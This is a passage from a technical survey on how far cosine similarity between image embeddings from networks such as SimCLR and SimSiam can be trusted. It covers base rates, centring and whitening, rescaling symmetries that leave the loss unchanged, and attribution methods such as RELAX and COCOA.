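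A simple model shows how high unrelated images can score. Take two independent vectors whose coordinates follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and apply a ReLU to both. Half of the coordinates become zero. The average of a coordinate is now $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or 0.40, and the average of its square is 1/2. If $a$ and $b$ are matching coordinates of the two vectors, they are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages, $1/(2\pi)$. In high dimension, the cosine is then close to

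$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[ab]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}=\frac{1/(2\pi)}{1/2}=\frac{1}{\pi}\approx 0.32$$

The expected cosine between unrelated vectors is 0 before the ReLU and about 0.32 after it. With 2,048 coordinates, about 95% of unrelated pairs have a cosine between 0.29 and 0.35 after the ReLU. Someone who took 0 as the baseline would judge every pair moderately similar, although the vectors are unrelated by construction.

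The same reasoning gives a formula for real features. If $\mu$ is the average feature vector over many images, two images drawn independently have an expected cosine of roughly

$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h\|^2}$$

The base rate is thus the share of the average squared length that comes from the mean. Pooling raises this share, because averaging over positions reduces variation but leaves the mean unchanged. A ResNet-50 usually averages over 49 positions. If these were independent in the Gaussian model, the base rate would rise from 0.32 to 0.96. The actual effect is smaller because neighbouring positions in a photograph are far from independent. Sparse features lower the base rate. If each coordinate is active for a random 5% of images, always at the same strength, the expected cosine is 0.05.

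The value $1/\pi$ is therefore an illustration, not a constant of ResNets. One can estimate the base rate for any network by averaging the cosine over random pairs of images. *Mind the Gap* (2022) reports average cosines of 0.56, 0.47 and 0.51 for three trained models, with no pair below 0.01. It calls this the cone effect because the embeddings occupy a narrow cone instead of the whole sphere.

The cone exists before training. In *Mind the Gap*, features from an untrained ResNet had an average pairwise cosine of 0.99, and the cone persisted when the inputs were random noise. Repeated ReLUs explain much of this. In very wide random layers without biases, two inputs that start at right angles have a cosine of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.87 after ten. Training then partly spreads the features out.

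The base rate also depends on the images. Restrepo et al. (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings*, expect medical images to occupy a narrower cone than everyday photographs because medical images are more alike. Two unrelated chest X-rays could then have a higher cosine similarity than two photographs of the same kind of animal, so a threshold chosen on one collection may fail on another.

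### Centring and whitening

Centring removes the base rate by subtracting the average feature $\mu$ from every vector before computing the cosine. In the Gaussian model, the expected cosine between unrelated vectors falls from 0.32 to about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.022 for 2,048 coordinates. Centred vectors can have negative coordinates, so negative cosines become possible again.

Centring can also change which image is closest. Suppose the average feature is (4, 4), the query is (5, 4), and there are two candidates:

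| Candidate | Cosine | Distance | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (10, 4) | 0.96 | 5 | 1 |
| B = (4, 5) | 0.98 | 1.4 | 0 |

Candidate B is closer to the query by ordinary cosine and by Euclidean distance. After centring, the query becomes (1, 0), A becomes (6, 0) and B becomes (0, 1), so the query's cosine is 1 with A and 0 with B. A differs from the average image in the same direction as the query, but by more, while B differs in an unrelated direction. The distance column is the same before and after centring because subtracting the same vector from two points doesn't change the distance between them. *SimpleShot* (2019), which classifies images from a few examples, pairs centring with normalisation because centring alone would leave its Euclidean neighbours unchanged.

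The centred cosine depends on which images are averaged to get $\mu$. If the images are varied, $\mu$ contains what photographs in general have in common. If they are all of dogs, $\mu$ also contains what dogs have in common, so subtracting it leaves mainly the differences between dogs.

Centring does not correct for unequal variance. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and another of 1, the first contributes on average 100 times as much to the squared length and largely determines the cosine. Standardising corrects this by dividing each centred coordinate by its standard deviation. Whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates, so that all directions have variance 1. Two coordinates that always have the same value count twice in ordinary cosine, but count as one direction after whitening.

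*Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) gives one argument for whitening. It proves that for whitened features and two equally common classes, the best linear probe under squared error separates the classes along the line between their averages. Assigning each image to the nearest class average uses the same line, so Euclidean distance on whitened features agrees with what a linear probe would learn. Without whitening, rescaling a coordinate can change the distances but not the information in the features.

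Whitening amplifies directions with little variance, some of which may contain only noise. The loss does not determine how the directions are weighted before or after whitening, and some rescalings of $h$ leave the loss exactly unchanged. *Whitening Consistently Improves Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) partly avoids these problems by whitening during training, so that the network adapts to it. This gave self-supervised methods better or comparable results with linear probes and improved nearest-neighbour classification. But these results do not show that whitening the features of an existing SimCLR network would help.

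### Cosine and Euclidean neighbours on backbone features

The obvious way to choose a measure for $h$ is to compare the nearest neighbours under each measure, using the same frozen features. Five measures would cover the main options: cosine on the raw, centred and whitened features, and Euclidean distance on the raw and whitened features. Centring does not change Euclidean distance, so that combination needs no separate test. Published comparisons of this kind for SimCLR and SimSiam seem scarce.

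*Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification* (2021) compares squared Euclidean distance with cosine similarity on a dataset of 200 bird species. With 128 neighbours, distance gave 63.67% accuracy and cosine gave 63.33%. But the features were already normalised, so the two measures must rank neighbours identically. The temperature that weights the neighbours' votes differed, at 0.06 for distance and 0.1 for cosine. If the votes are exponential, as in Wu and colleagues' classifier, a temperature of 0.06 for squared distance is equivalent to 0.03 for cosine. The 0.34-point difference then reflects the temperatures and is not evidence about whether the length of $h$ matters.

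*Diagnosing and Remedying Shot Sensitivity with Cosine Few-Shot Learners* (2022) used labels to train networks to classify images from a few examples, with either cosine or Euclidean distance, and then swapped the measures at test time. The networks tended to behave like others trained with the same measure, regardless of which one was used in testing. This is some evidence that the measure used in training matters more than the one used afterwards. A SimCLR backbone has no such training measure, because the loss doesn't compare its features directly.

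Recent practice varies, even within a single paper. *Masked Swingers* (2026) evaluates frozen features with a nearest-neighbour classifier that standardises every coordinate, normalises the result and weights votes by cosine similarity. For image retrieval and for recognising individual animals, it normalises the features without standardising them first, then ranks by cosine similarity. The two procedures can therefore return different nearest neighbours for the same image, although both use cosine similarity on frozen features.

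## Counterexamples: changes to the features that the loss cannot detect

Measurements show how far the angles in $h$ and $z$ differ in particular trained networks. A counterexample shows that two networks with exactly the same loss on every batch can have different cosines between their features, so the loss cannot be the reason to trust either set of cosines. Recommender systems trained on dot products have this problem, and so do the backbone features of SimCLR and SimSiam, but SimCLR's projected embeddings do not.

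### Cosines that depend on an arbitrary scale

The best-known counterexample comes from *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024), which studied simple recommender models at Netflix. Such a model approximates a table $X$, with a row for each user and a column for each item, by $XAB^\top$. Each row of $B$ is an item's embedding, each row of $XA$ is a user's, and their dot product predicts whether the user will want the item. After training, people often compare two items by cosine, although the loss includes no comparison between items.

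One common training objective is

$$\|X-XAB^\top\|^2+\lambda\,\|AB^\top\|^2$$

where the second term, the regulariser, discourages large values. $A$ and $B$ appear only through their product. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. Replacing $A$ by $AD$ and $B$ by $BD^{-1}$ leaves the product unchanged, because $D$ and its inverse cancel, so the predictions and the loss stay the same. The cosines between items generally change.

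Suppose a user has the embedding (1, 1) and two films have the embeddings (3, 1) and (1, 3). Both films score 4 for this user, and their cosine similarity to each other is 0.60. If we multiply the second number in every user's embedding by 10 and divide the second number in every film's embedding by 10, the user becomes (1, 10) and the films become (3, 0.1) and (1, 0.3). Both films still score 4, but their cosine similarity is now 0.97.

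The effect is extreme when the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items. The best product then has the form $VSV^\top$, where $V$ is an orthogonal matrix and $S$ is diagonal. If all of $S$ goes into $A$, then $A=VS$ and $B=V$. The rows of $V$ are orthogonal, so the cosine between any two different items is 0. If all of $S$ goes into $B$ instead, the cosines between items are generally not zero, and the cosines between users are exactly those of the raw data. Both versions make the same recommendations because the product is the same.

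Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, with 50-dimensional embeddings. Three rescalings of one trained model, none of them extreme, gave very different similarities between the items.

### Why a different regulariser removes the freedom

A second common objective penalises the two sets of embeddings separately:

$$\|X-XAB^\top\|^2+\lambda\big(\|XA\|^2+\|B\|^2\big)$$

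Suppose one coordinate has total length $a$ across all users and $b$ across all items. Multiplying the users' values by $s$ and dividing the items' values by $s$ changes the penalty on that coordinate to $s^2a^2+b^2/s^2$. The penalty is lowest at a single value of $s$, which makes the two lengths equal. In the film example, the rescaling raises the penalty on the second coordinate from 11 to about 100. The only changes the loss still cannot detect are rotations and reflections of all the embeddings together, which do not affect cosines.

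The cosines are then unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity. The first objective also predicted held-out data better in earlier experiments, so switching to the second may make predictions worse. Their most direct remedy is to train on cosine similarity itself. Another is to multiply the embeddings together and compare rows of the product $XAB^\top$, where $D$ cancels. They expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, because different layers may have different regularisers.

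Cosine can also go wrong after training for reasons other than rescaling. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used embeddings from the language model BERT to compare pairs of sentences that use the same word. For the most frequent words, people judged that 54% of the pairs used the word in the same sense, but a threshold on cosine classified only 25% that way. They link this gap to frequent words having more widely scattered embeddings, a different mechanism from Steck and colleagues' matrix $D$.

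### A sphere constraint is almost enough

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the counterexample but blames the training objective rather than cosine similarity. Bouhsine argues that embeddings cannot be rescaled if training keeps them all on the unit sphere, and lists SimCLR and CLIP as safe for this reason. The two papers differ little in practice, since Steck and colleagues had already recommended training on cosine similarity.

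The proof has a gap, however. Bouhsine's Proposition 8 says that if all item embeddings have length 1, any rescaling other than $D=I$ changes the length of at least one of them. Let the rescaling multiply the squared coordinate $b_i^2$ by $s_i$. An item keeps its length of 1 if

$$\sum_i (s_i-1)\,b_i^2=0$$

Bouhsine concludes that $b_i$ must be zero wherever $s_i$ differs from 1, but the contributions of factors above 1 can cancel those of factors below 1.

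The points $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ are a counterexample. Multiplying their first coordinates by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and their second by $\sqrt{0.5}$ moves them to about (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both points still have length 1, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. Dividing the users' coordinates by the same factors keeps every prediction the same.

The loss can fail to detect a rescaling even when both users and items are normalised. If the two users start at (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), where the items end up, the inverse rescaling takes them to $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, where the items started. Users and items exchange places, so all four embeddings keep length 1 and every cosine between a user and an item stays the same. Adding more points does not always rule out such a rescaling. In $d$ dimensions there are $2^d$ points whose coordinates are all $\pm1/\sqrt d$, and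 any rescaling whose factors $s_i$ average 1 keeps every one of them on the sphere.

The proposition becomes true if the points are varied enough. For a diagonal $D$ in $k$ dimensions, it is enough that $k$ of the items have linearly independent vectors of squared coordinates. In the example, adding a third item at (1, 0) would be enough, because the rescaling changes its length to 1.22. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) gives the condition for any linear map, which is that the matrices $xx^\top$ formed from the embeddings $x$ span all symmetric matrices. A linear map that keeps the embeddings at length 1 must then preserve all angles.

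In 128 dimensions, this takes at least 128 × 129 / 2 = 8,256 embeddings. Points in general position meet the condition once there are enough of them, and ImageNet has more than a million images. Bouhsine's conclusion will therefore usually hold for large datasets, but placing the embeddings on the sphere does not by itself guarantee it.

### SimCLR's shared encoder gives a stronger guarantee

In SimCLR, any change to the projected embeddings $z$ that preserves all the scores also preserves all the cosines, even if the embeddings are not in general position. This is because one encoder produces both sides of every comparison, and the scores are the cosines between images. In a recommender system, the loss contains only scores between users and items, so rescaling can change the cosine between two items without changing the loss.

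Suppose each point in the two-point example is the embedding of both views of one image. The rescaling, which leaves the recommender's loss unchanged, raises the cosine between the two images' embeddings from 0 to 0.5. At temperature 0.5, this raises SimCLR's loss from 0.24 to 0.55.

The cosines also determine the normalised embeddings up to a rotation or reflection. For any numbers $c_i$,

$$\Big\|\sum_i c_iz_i\Big\|^2=\sum_{i,j}c_ic_j\,z_i\cdot z_j$$

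so if two sets of unit vectors have the same pairwise cosines, every weighted sum of the first set has the same length as the matching sum of the second. The linear map that takes one set to the other then preserves all lengths, and such a map can only rotate or reflect.

This argument shows only that changing a given network's cosines, for pairs that the loss compares, must change at least one score. Reshuffled batches can eventually bring any two images together for comparison. More than one set of cosines may still give the lowest loss, and two training runs can reach similar losses with different arrangements of the images.

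CLIP has a weaker guarantee than SimCLR. It uses separate encoders for images and captions, and its loss contains only cosines between an image and a caption. Like the cosine between two films, the cosine between two images does not appear in the loss, so CLIP needs the condition on varied embeddings, which SimCLR does not need.

### SimSiam's loss constrains angles between images much less

SimSiam also shares its encoder between the two views, but it has no negatives, so no term in its loss compares different images. When the loss is at its minimum of −1, each prediction $p$ points in the same direction as its target $z$. Applying one invertible linear map to all the predictions and targets preserves this, so the loss stays at −1, but the angles between the embeddings of different images can change a great deal. For example, if two images have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), halving the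 second coordinate raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.6.

SimSiam's default architecture allows such a change exactly. Its projection head ends in batch normalisation, which rescales each coordinate, then multiplies it by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Halving one coordinate's gain and offset halves that coordinate of $z$, and the predictor's first and last layers can adjust to compensate. Chen and He found that training works equally well without the learned gain and offset, reaching 68.2% accuracy without them and 68.1% with them. Removing them fixes the scale of each coordinate, so this change is no longer possible.

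The loss of a trained network normally stays above −1. Rescaling $z$ then changes the loss, because it changes the remaining angles within positive pairs, but the loss still doesn't directly measure the angle between the embeddings of two different images.

The predictor weakens the connection further, because the loss compares $p$ with $z$ instead of $z$ with $z$. How much this matters depends on how much the predictor changes the direction of its input. In *The Edge of Orthogonality*, Richemond, Tam and colleagues (2023) studied BYOL with a linear predictor and found that, apart from an overall scale, the predictor's eigenvalues approached either 0 or 1 during training, with a growing share at 1. A predictor whose eigenvalues were all 1 would leave $z$ unchanged. They prove that the predictor reaches this limit if the difference between the two branches shrinks to zero. SimSiam's predictor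 cannot reach it in every dimension because it has a narrow middle layer.

Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, found that a linear predictor gradually lines up with the main axes of its input's correlation matrix. It then scales $z$ along those axes. Scaling all of them equally would leave directions unchanged, but the best factor is smaller along axes that augmentations disturb more. It was 0.8 in the earlier one-number example, where the noise had variance 0.25, and it would be 0.5 along a second axis with noise of variance 1. With these two factors, the predictor would turn (1, 1) into (0.8, 0.5), a rotation of 13 degrees.

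The shared-encoder argument therefore does not apply to SimSiam, mainly because SimSiam has no negatives and partly because of the predictor. *Towards the Generalization of Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) likewise finds that its theory does not directly imply that BYOL or SimSiam separates classes. In its experiments, however, SimSiam improved on the paper's measure of separation during training.

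### Rescaling the channels of $h$

Backbone features have a freedom much like the one Steck and colleagues found. The argument that follows is an original derivation, not a published result about SimCLR or SimSiam, but it needs only one well-known property of ReLU. For any positive number $c$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(cx)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

Each number in $h$ is a channel's average after a ReLU, so tripling the channel's input to the ReLU triples that number. The first layer of the projection head then multiplies $h$ by $W^{(1)}$. If the column that reads the tripled channel shrinks to a third, the result is the same as before. For a diagonal matrix $D$ of positive numbers, one for each channel,

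$$\big(W^{(1)}D^{-1}\big)\big(Dh\big)=W^{(1)}h$$

Everything after this point is identical, including $z$, SimSiam's $p$, and the loss on every possible batch. The cosine between backbone features becomes

$$\cos(Dh,Dh')=\frac{\sum_i d_i^2\,h_ih'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2h_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2h_i'^2}}$$

so a tripled channel counts nine times as much. The next table shows the effect on a query $q$ and two candidates, $u$ and $v$.

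| Change | $q$ | $u$ | $v$ | Cosine of $q$ with $u$, $v$ | Distance of $q$ from $u$, $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | 0.949, 0.894 | 1, 2 |
| second channel tripled | (1, 3) | (2, 3) | (1, 9) | 0.965, 0.978 | 1, 6 |
| first channel tripled | (3, 1) | (6, 1) | (3, 3) | 0.988, 0.894 | 3, 2 |

By cosine, $u$ is the nearest neighbour in the first network and $v$ is the nearest in the second, although both networks produce the same $z$ for every image. Euclidean distance has the same problem, since tripling the first channel reverses its ranking. Rescaling a channel is like changing its units, just as a comparison of people by height and weight depends on whether height is in metres or centimetres.

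Each block of a ResNet adds its input to its output, which restricts the possible rescalings. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) shows that a rescaling still works if each channel has the same factor at all the layers that these additions connect. It also proves that the only invertible linear maps that pass through a ReLU in this way are positive rescalings and reorderings of the channels, which excludes general rotations. The backbone's architecture thus distinguishes the individual channels from other directions in feature space but does not fix their relative scales.

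One experiment tested this by transforming one layer of a small network without skip connections, freezing everything up to that layer and retraining the rest. Random rescalings and reorderings reduced accuracy much less than random rotations did, as the theory predicts.

If a layer can be added after the backbone, it can multiply the features by any invertible matrix, not just a diagonal one, because the head's first layer can undo the change. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) measured the effect in two small classifiers by inserting such a matrix before the final layer and its inverse into that layer. Predictions stayed the same on every test image, but the cosine similarity between two images changed by an average of 0.13 for handwritten digits and 0.05 for CIFAR-10 photographs. On both datasets, each image kept about eight of its ten nearest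 neighbours. With a stronger matrix, which stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, 37% of the CIFAR-10 images had a different nearest neighbour.

Cain chose these matrices, so the experiments show how much cosines can change, not how much they vary between real training runs. The networks were also supervised, but a similar test would be easy to run on any SimCLR checkpoint that includes its projection head.

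Standardising the features removes the dependence on channel scale. Whitening, which Cain suggests, removes the dependence on any invertible matrix, apart from a rotation. In Cain's digits network, the variance along different directions ranged from 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening. Neither method shows which channels should count most when someone judges whether two images are alike.

### How weight decay chooses a scale

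Weight decay penalises the squared length of the weights, so unlike the loss it does depend on the channel scales. Let the weights leading into a channel have length $a$ and the weights reading it have length $b$. Rescaling the channel by $c$ changes their combined penalty to $c^2a^2+b^2/c^2$, the same expression as in Steck and colleagues' second objective. Its minimum is at

$$c=\sqrt{b/a}$$

where both lengths are equal. *PathProx* (2022) proves that this balance must hold for every ReLU unit at the lowest value of a loss with weight decay. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the balanced scale is unique, and *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) that even a vanishingly small weight decay leads to weights of the smallest possible total size. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*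 (2026) penalises imbalance directly, which also selects a scale without changing what the network can compute.

In the table's example, suppose the weights into the second channel have length 1 and the weights that read it have length 9. Tripling the channel makes both lengths 3 and lowers the penalty from 82 to 18, so weight decay would favour the network in which $v$ is nearest. If both lengths had started at 3, it would favour the network in which $u$ is nearest.

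The balanced scale is only partly arbitrary, because it enlarges the channels that the projection head weights most heavily. The cosine of $h$ is therefore connected to the loss, but only loosely, because the balance does not depend on how the head combines channels. If the head uses only the difference between two channels, the features (1, 0) and (5, 4) produce the same output, yet their cosine is 0.78.

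### Batch normalisation and the starting weights

With batch normalisation, the learned gain and offset determine the size of a channel, and multiplying both by three triples it. The normalisation cancels the length of the weights just before it, so penalising those weights has no effect on the channel's size. Godfrey and colleagues show that networks with batch normalisation therefore keep the freedom to rescale channels, and that the weights before the normalisation can also change length without any effect. Only a fixed gain and offset would fix the scale directly.

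The result then depends on whether weight decay applies to the gains and offsets. If it does, it balances their size against the size of the weights that read the channel. If it doesn't, the penalty keeps falling as the channel grows and those weights shrink, so no finite scale is best.

Without weight decay, the initial weights have a permanent effect on the trained ones. Tian and colleagues prove this for the encoder and predictor in a linear version of BYOL and SimSiam. When training takes very small steps, the difference between the two layers' squared weights stays constant, whereas with weight decay it shrinks exponentially. The same holds for the weights on either side of a ReLU channel, because scaling one side up and the other down to compensate leaves the loss unchanged. Two backbones could therefore start with different channel scales, learn to produce the same $z$ for every image,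 and still give an image different nearest neighbors in $h$.

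## Tests of explanation methods that compare features by cosine

If two backbones give an image different nearest neighbours, explanations based on their features can differ too. To explain an encoder, researchers often use the cosine between backbone features $h$ to decide which pixels matter. They mostly rely on attribution methods, which score each pixel by its contribution to one number, such as a classifier's probability for "dog".

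Attribution methods explain a single number, and an encoder provides no obvious one. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, contrast encoders with a model that predicts a prostate cancer patient's risk of dying with and without treatment. A doctor can ask which inputs drive either prediction, or the difference between them. A ResNet-50 backbone outputs 2,048 numbers, and usually nobody knows what any one of them stands for. Before using an attribution method, the researcher therefore has to choose an explanation target, a single number calculated from the whole vector.

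### Three ways to get one number from a vector

Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, compare an image with masked copies of itself. They hide random parts of the image $X$, pass what remains through the encoder $f$, and measure the cosine between the new feature $\bar h$ and the original $h$. The importance of pixel $(i,j)$ is the average cosine over many masks $M$, weighted by how visible each mask leaves that pixel:

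$$R_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_M\big[\cos(h,\bar h)\,M_{ij}\big],\qquad \bar h=f(X\odot M)$$

A pixel scores high if the masked copies that show it tend to have embeddings that point in nearly the same direction as the original image's. RELAX makes each mask by filling a 7 by 7 grid with random zeros and ones and smoothly enlarging it to the size of the image, so the mask hides patches instead of scattered pixels. The masking scheme comes from RISE, a 2018 method for explaining classifiers.

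Crabbé and van der Schaar use a dot product, in a method they call label-free feature importance. For an image $x$ and an altered version $\tilde x$, their target is

$$g_x(\tilde x)=f(x)\cdot f(\tilde x)$$

They reach it by explaining each coordinate of the feature separately, weighting each explanation by that coordinate's value, and adding up the results, so a coordinate with value zero contributes nothing. For most attribution methods, explaining $g_x$ gives the same total with one calculation instead of 2,048.

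Both targets measure an image's similarity to itself, which is often not what people want to know. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, proposed COCOA, which can show why an image resembles pictures of dogs, for example. The user picks a corpus $C$ of images to compare with and a foil $F$ of images to contrast them with:

$$\gamma(x)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\cos\big(f(x),f(c)\big)-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{v\in F}\cos\big(f(x),f(v)\big)$$

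Suppose a photograph has three regions: a large dog, a bare lawn, and a small dog on grass. The encoder has one channel for dogs and one for grass, and the photograph's feature, (4, 4), is the sum of the regions' features. Each of three masks shows one region. COCOA's corpus is a picture of only a dog, with the feature (1, 0), and its foil is a picture of only grass, with the feature (0, 1).

| Visible region | Feature | Cosine with whole | Dot product with whole | Corpus minus foil |
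|---|---|---|---|---|
| large dog | (3, 0) | 0.71 | 12 | 1 |
| lawn | (0, 3) | 0.71 | 12 | −1 |
| small dog on grass | (1, 1) | 1 | 8 | 0 |

With three masks, each region's score is a third of the value in the table. The small dog on grass is the most important region by cosine, because it has the same mix of dog and grass as the whole photograph, but the least important by dot product, because its feature is so short. The large dog ranks highest under COCOA. Each ranking is correct for its own target, so a reader of the map needs to know which target produced it.

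The targets behave even more differently under methods that use gradients. An image's cosine with itself is 1, the maximum, so the gradient at the unaltered image is zero and a plain gradient map would be blank. The dot product has the gradient

$$\nabla_{\tilde x}\,g_x(\tilde x)\Big|_{\tilde x=x}=\tfrac12\,\nabla_x\|f(x)\|^2$$

which measures only how each pixel changes the length of the feature. Integrated Gradients avoids both problems by adding up gradients along a path from a blurred copy to the image.

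Under Integrated Gradients, the pixel scores add up to the target's value at the image minus its value at the blurred copy. Crabbé and van der Schaar show that with their target, this sum equals the squared length of the image's feature, minus the target's value at the blurred copy. Doubling every feature would therefore quadruple all the scores, whereas scores from a cosine target would stay the same.

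### The reasons researchers give for cosine

Wickstrøm and colleagues give three reasons for using cosine similarity: direction carries the meaning in a neural network, cosine has no parameters to tune, and many self-supervised methods, including SimCLR and SimSiam, use it in their loss. They conclude from the last point that it is "the natural choice for measuring similarities in their latent space". Lin and colleagues also cite its use in these losses and its lack of parameters, and add that using it makes their results comparable with those of RELAX.

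Wickstrøm and colleagues cite *Learning with Hyperspherical Uniformity* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) for the claim about direction. That paper is about spreading a layer's weight vectors evenly over a sphere so that neurons do not duplicate one another. One sentence in its review of related work claims that angles preserve the key semantics and lengths do not, and credits twelve earlier papers. Some research of this kind builds the network around angles from the start. For example, *Deep Hyperspherical Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) replaced the usual convolution with one based on angles and trained the network on labels with an angular loss.

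Networks built this way can show that angles carry enough information for a task. They provide less evidence about a standard ResNet, which can also use length. In SimCLR and SimSiam, the lengths of $z$ and $p$ predicted how typical an image was.

The argument about parameters is correct but doesn't single out cosine. The dot product has no parameters either, nor does squared Euclidean distance. The argument does count against the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|h-\bar h\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, because someone has to choose its width $\sigma$, and Lin and colleagues know of no principled way to do that for explanations. But a very wide Gaussian is approximately

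$$1-\frac{\|h-\bar h\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If all pixels are visible equally often, this ranks them in the same order as the negative squared distance, whatever the width. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) uses the exponential of the negative squared distance to compare features with prototypes, which are representative vectors for each class. The predicted class there is that of the nearest prototype, whatever the width.

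Cosine similarity has no parameters, but one still has to choose which layer to compare, whether to centre the features, and how to scale the channels.

These methods explain $h$, although the argument from the loss would be strongest for $z$. Wickstrøm and colleagues assume that the features come from a ReLU and are therefore never negative, which fits $h$ but not SimCLR's $z$. Lin and colleagues also rely on non-negative features, from their SimCLR and SimSiam encoders, to decide how many foil images they need. Their formula requires about 1,060 images if features are never negative and about 4,240 if features can be negative. They used 1,500. Crabbé and van der Schaar also explain the backbone of their SimCLR network.

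In a study of CT scans, Wickstrøm, Østmo and colleagues (2022), in *A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval*, even point out that SimSiam's loss is not computed on $h$, and then explain $h$ by cosine. (The formula they print for the loss does contain $h$, but in Chen and He's SimSiam the cosine compares $p$ with $z$.)

The choice of layer can change which regions an explanation highlights. Suppose that in the three-region example the projection head shrinks the grass channel to a tenth of its value. In $h$, the lawn and the large dog each have a cosine of 0.71 with the whole photograph, so a map based on $h$ would rate them equally. In $z$, the lawn's cosine falls to 0.10 and the large dog's rises to 0.995, so the map would show the lawn only faintly.

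Even within $h$, rescaling a channel can change the map without changing the loss. If the grass channel doubles, the lawn's cosine in $h$ rises from 0.71 to 0.89 and the large dog's falls to 0.45, so the lawn looks about twice as important as the dog.

RELAX's case for cosine doesn't depend entirely on the loss. Wickstrøm and colleagues also recommend cosine for encoders trained without that loss, based on their other two reasons.

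### What RELAX's evaluations measured

Wickstrøm and colleagues tested RELAX on three ResNet-50 encoders trained on ImageNet: a supervised one, SimCLR, and the clustering-based self-supervised method SwAV. Most of their tests check whether high-scoring pixels lie on objects that people have outlined in photographs from two standard collections, VOC and COCO. The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring pixel. The relevance rank is the share of high-scoring pixels that lie on an object. The table gives RELAX's results for SimCLR, in percent, next to those of the best of three gradient methods.

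| Test | Best gradient method | RELAX |
|---|---|---|
| pointing game, VOC | 60.1 | 68.7 |
| pointing game, COCO | 75.9 | 85.2 |
| relevance rank, VOC | 41.2 | 54.2 |
| relevance rank, COCO | 53.6 | 69.8 |

RELAX scored best in every comparison, but the results don't show how much the cosine contributed. The gradient methods average the gradients of all 2,048 coordinates, which amounts to explaining the average coordinate of $h$. RELAX therefore differs from them both in what it explains and in its use of masks. A test of the cosine alone would keep the masks and change only the similarity measure, which Wickstrøm and colleagues leave to future work.

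In these tests, RELAX scored highest on the supervised encoder (for example, 72.6% in the pointing game on VOC), although such classifiers do not train with a cosine loss. The results give no sign that a cosine loss makes cosine explanations work better, but this evidence is weak because the three encoders differ in many other ways.

Such tests also assume the encoder should rely on the objects. If it relies on the background instead, an accurate map will highlight the background and score badly.

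Another test, monotonicity, measures how well the pixel scores track changes in a classifier's uncertainty. On SimCLR, RELAX scored 20.2 and the best gradient method scored 15.3. A variant called U-RELAX, which discards pixels whose importance varies a lot between masks, raised the score to 22.9 but lowered it for SwAV. The classifier was AlexNet, a separate and much older network, so the result suggests that the highlighted pixels are useful for recognising the object but does not show that SimCLR uses them.

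Wickstrøm and colleagues also showed 13 people six maps for each of ten images and asked them to pick the one closest to how they would explain the image's important content. Of the 130 votes, 79 went to RELAX, 29 to U-RELAX, 21 to the three gradient methods together, and 1 to random noise. Some participants said they preferred RELAX because it highlighted whole objects, while the gradient methods highlighted edges. The votes measure whether a map looks sensible to people, and a map can look sensible without describing the encoder correctly. RELAX and U-RELAX both use cosine, so we can't tell from the votes whether another similarity measure would have done as well.

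### How many masks RELAX needs

The formula for $R_{ij}$ averages over all possible masks, but in practice RELAX uses a random sample. Wickstrøm and colleagues prove that the error for a given pixel is below $t$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of masks $N$ satisfies

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

They use 3,000 masks and state that this keeps the error below 0.01 with probability 0.99. Their own formula gives a different figure. With $\delta=0.01$ the numerator is 5.30, so 3,000 masks guarantee an error below

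$$t=\sqrt{\frac{5.30}{6000}}\approx 0.030$$

and an error below 0.01 would take about 26,500 masks. The theorem also covers only one pixel at a time. To cover all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image at once, the same argument gives 0.052.

The mistake probably matters little in practice, since the bound is for the worst case. If the product of cosine and mask value has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 3,000 masks has a standard error of 0.0055, and about 99% of errors are below 0.014. Wickstrøm and colleagues also measured the error on ten images and found it was much lower than the bound.

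Their experiments use a slightly different average from the one in the theorem. It divides by the pixel's total visibility instead of by the number of masks, which removes the noise from some pixels happening to be visible more often. With this average, the high cosines between unrelated features in $h$ don't by themselves affect the ranking of pixels, because adding a constant to every similarity adds the same constant to every pixel's score.

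### Cosine against dot product in COCOA's tests

Lin and colleagues ran the most useful comparison of similarity measures, half of which is in an appendix. They applied explanation methods to a SimCLR network trained on ImageNet, a SimSiam network trained on CIFAR-10, and a supervised network trained on X-rays, and repeated every experiment with the dot product instead of the cosine.

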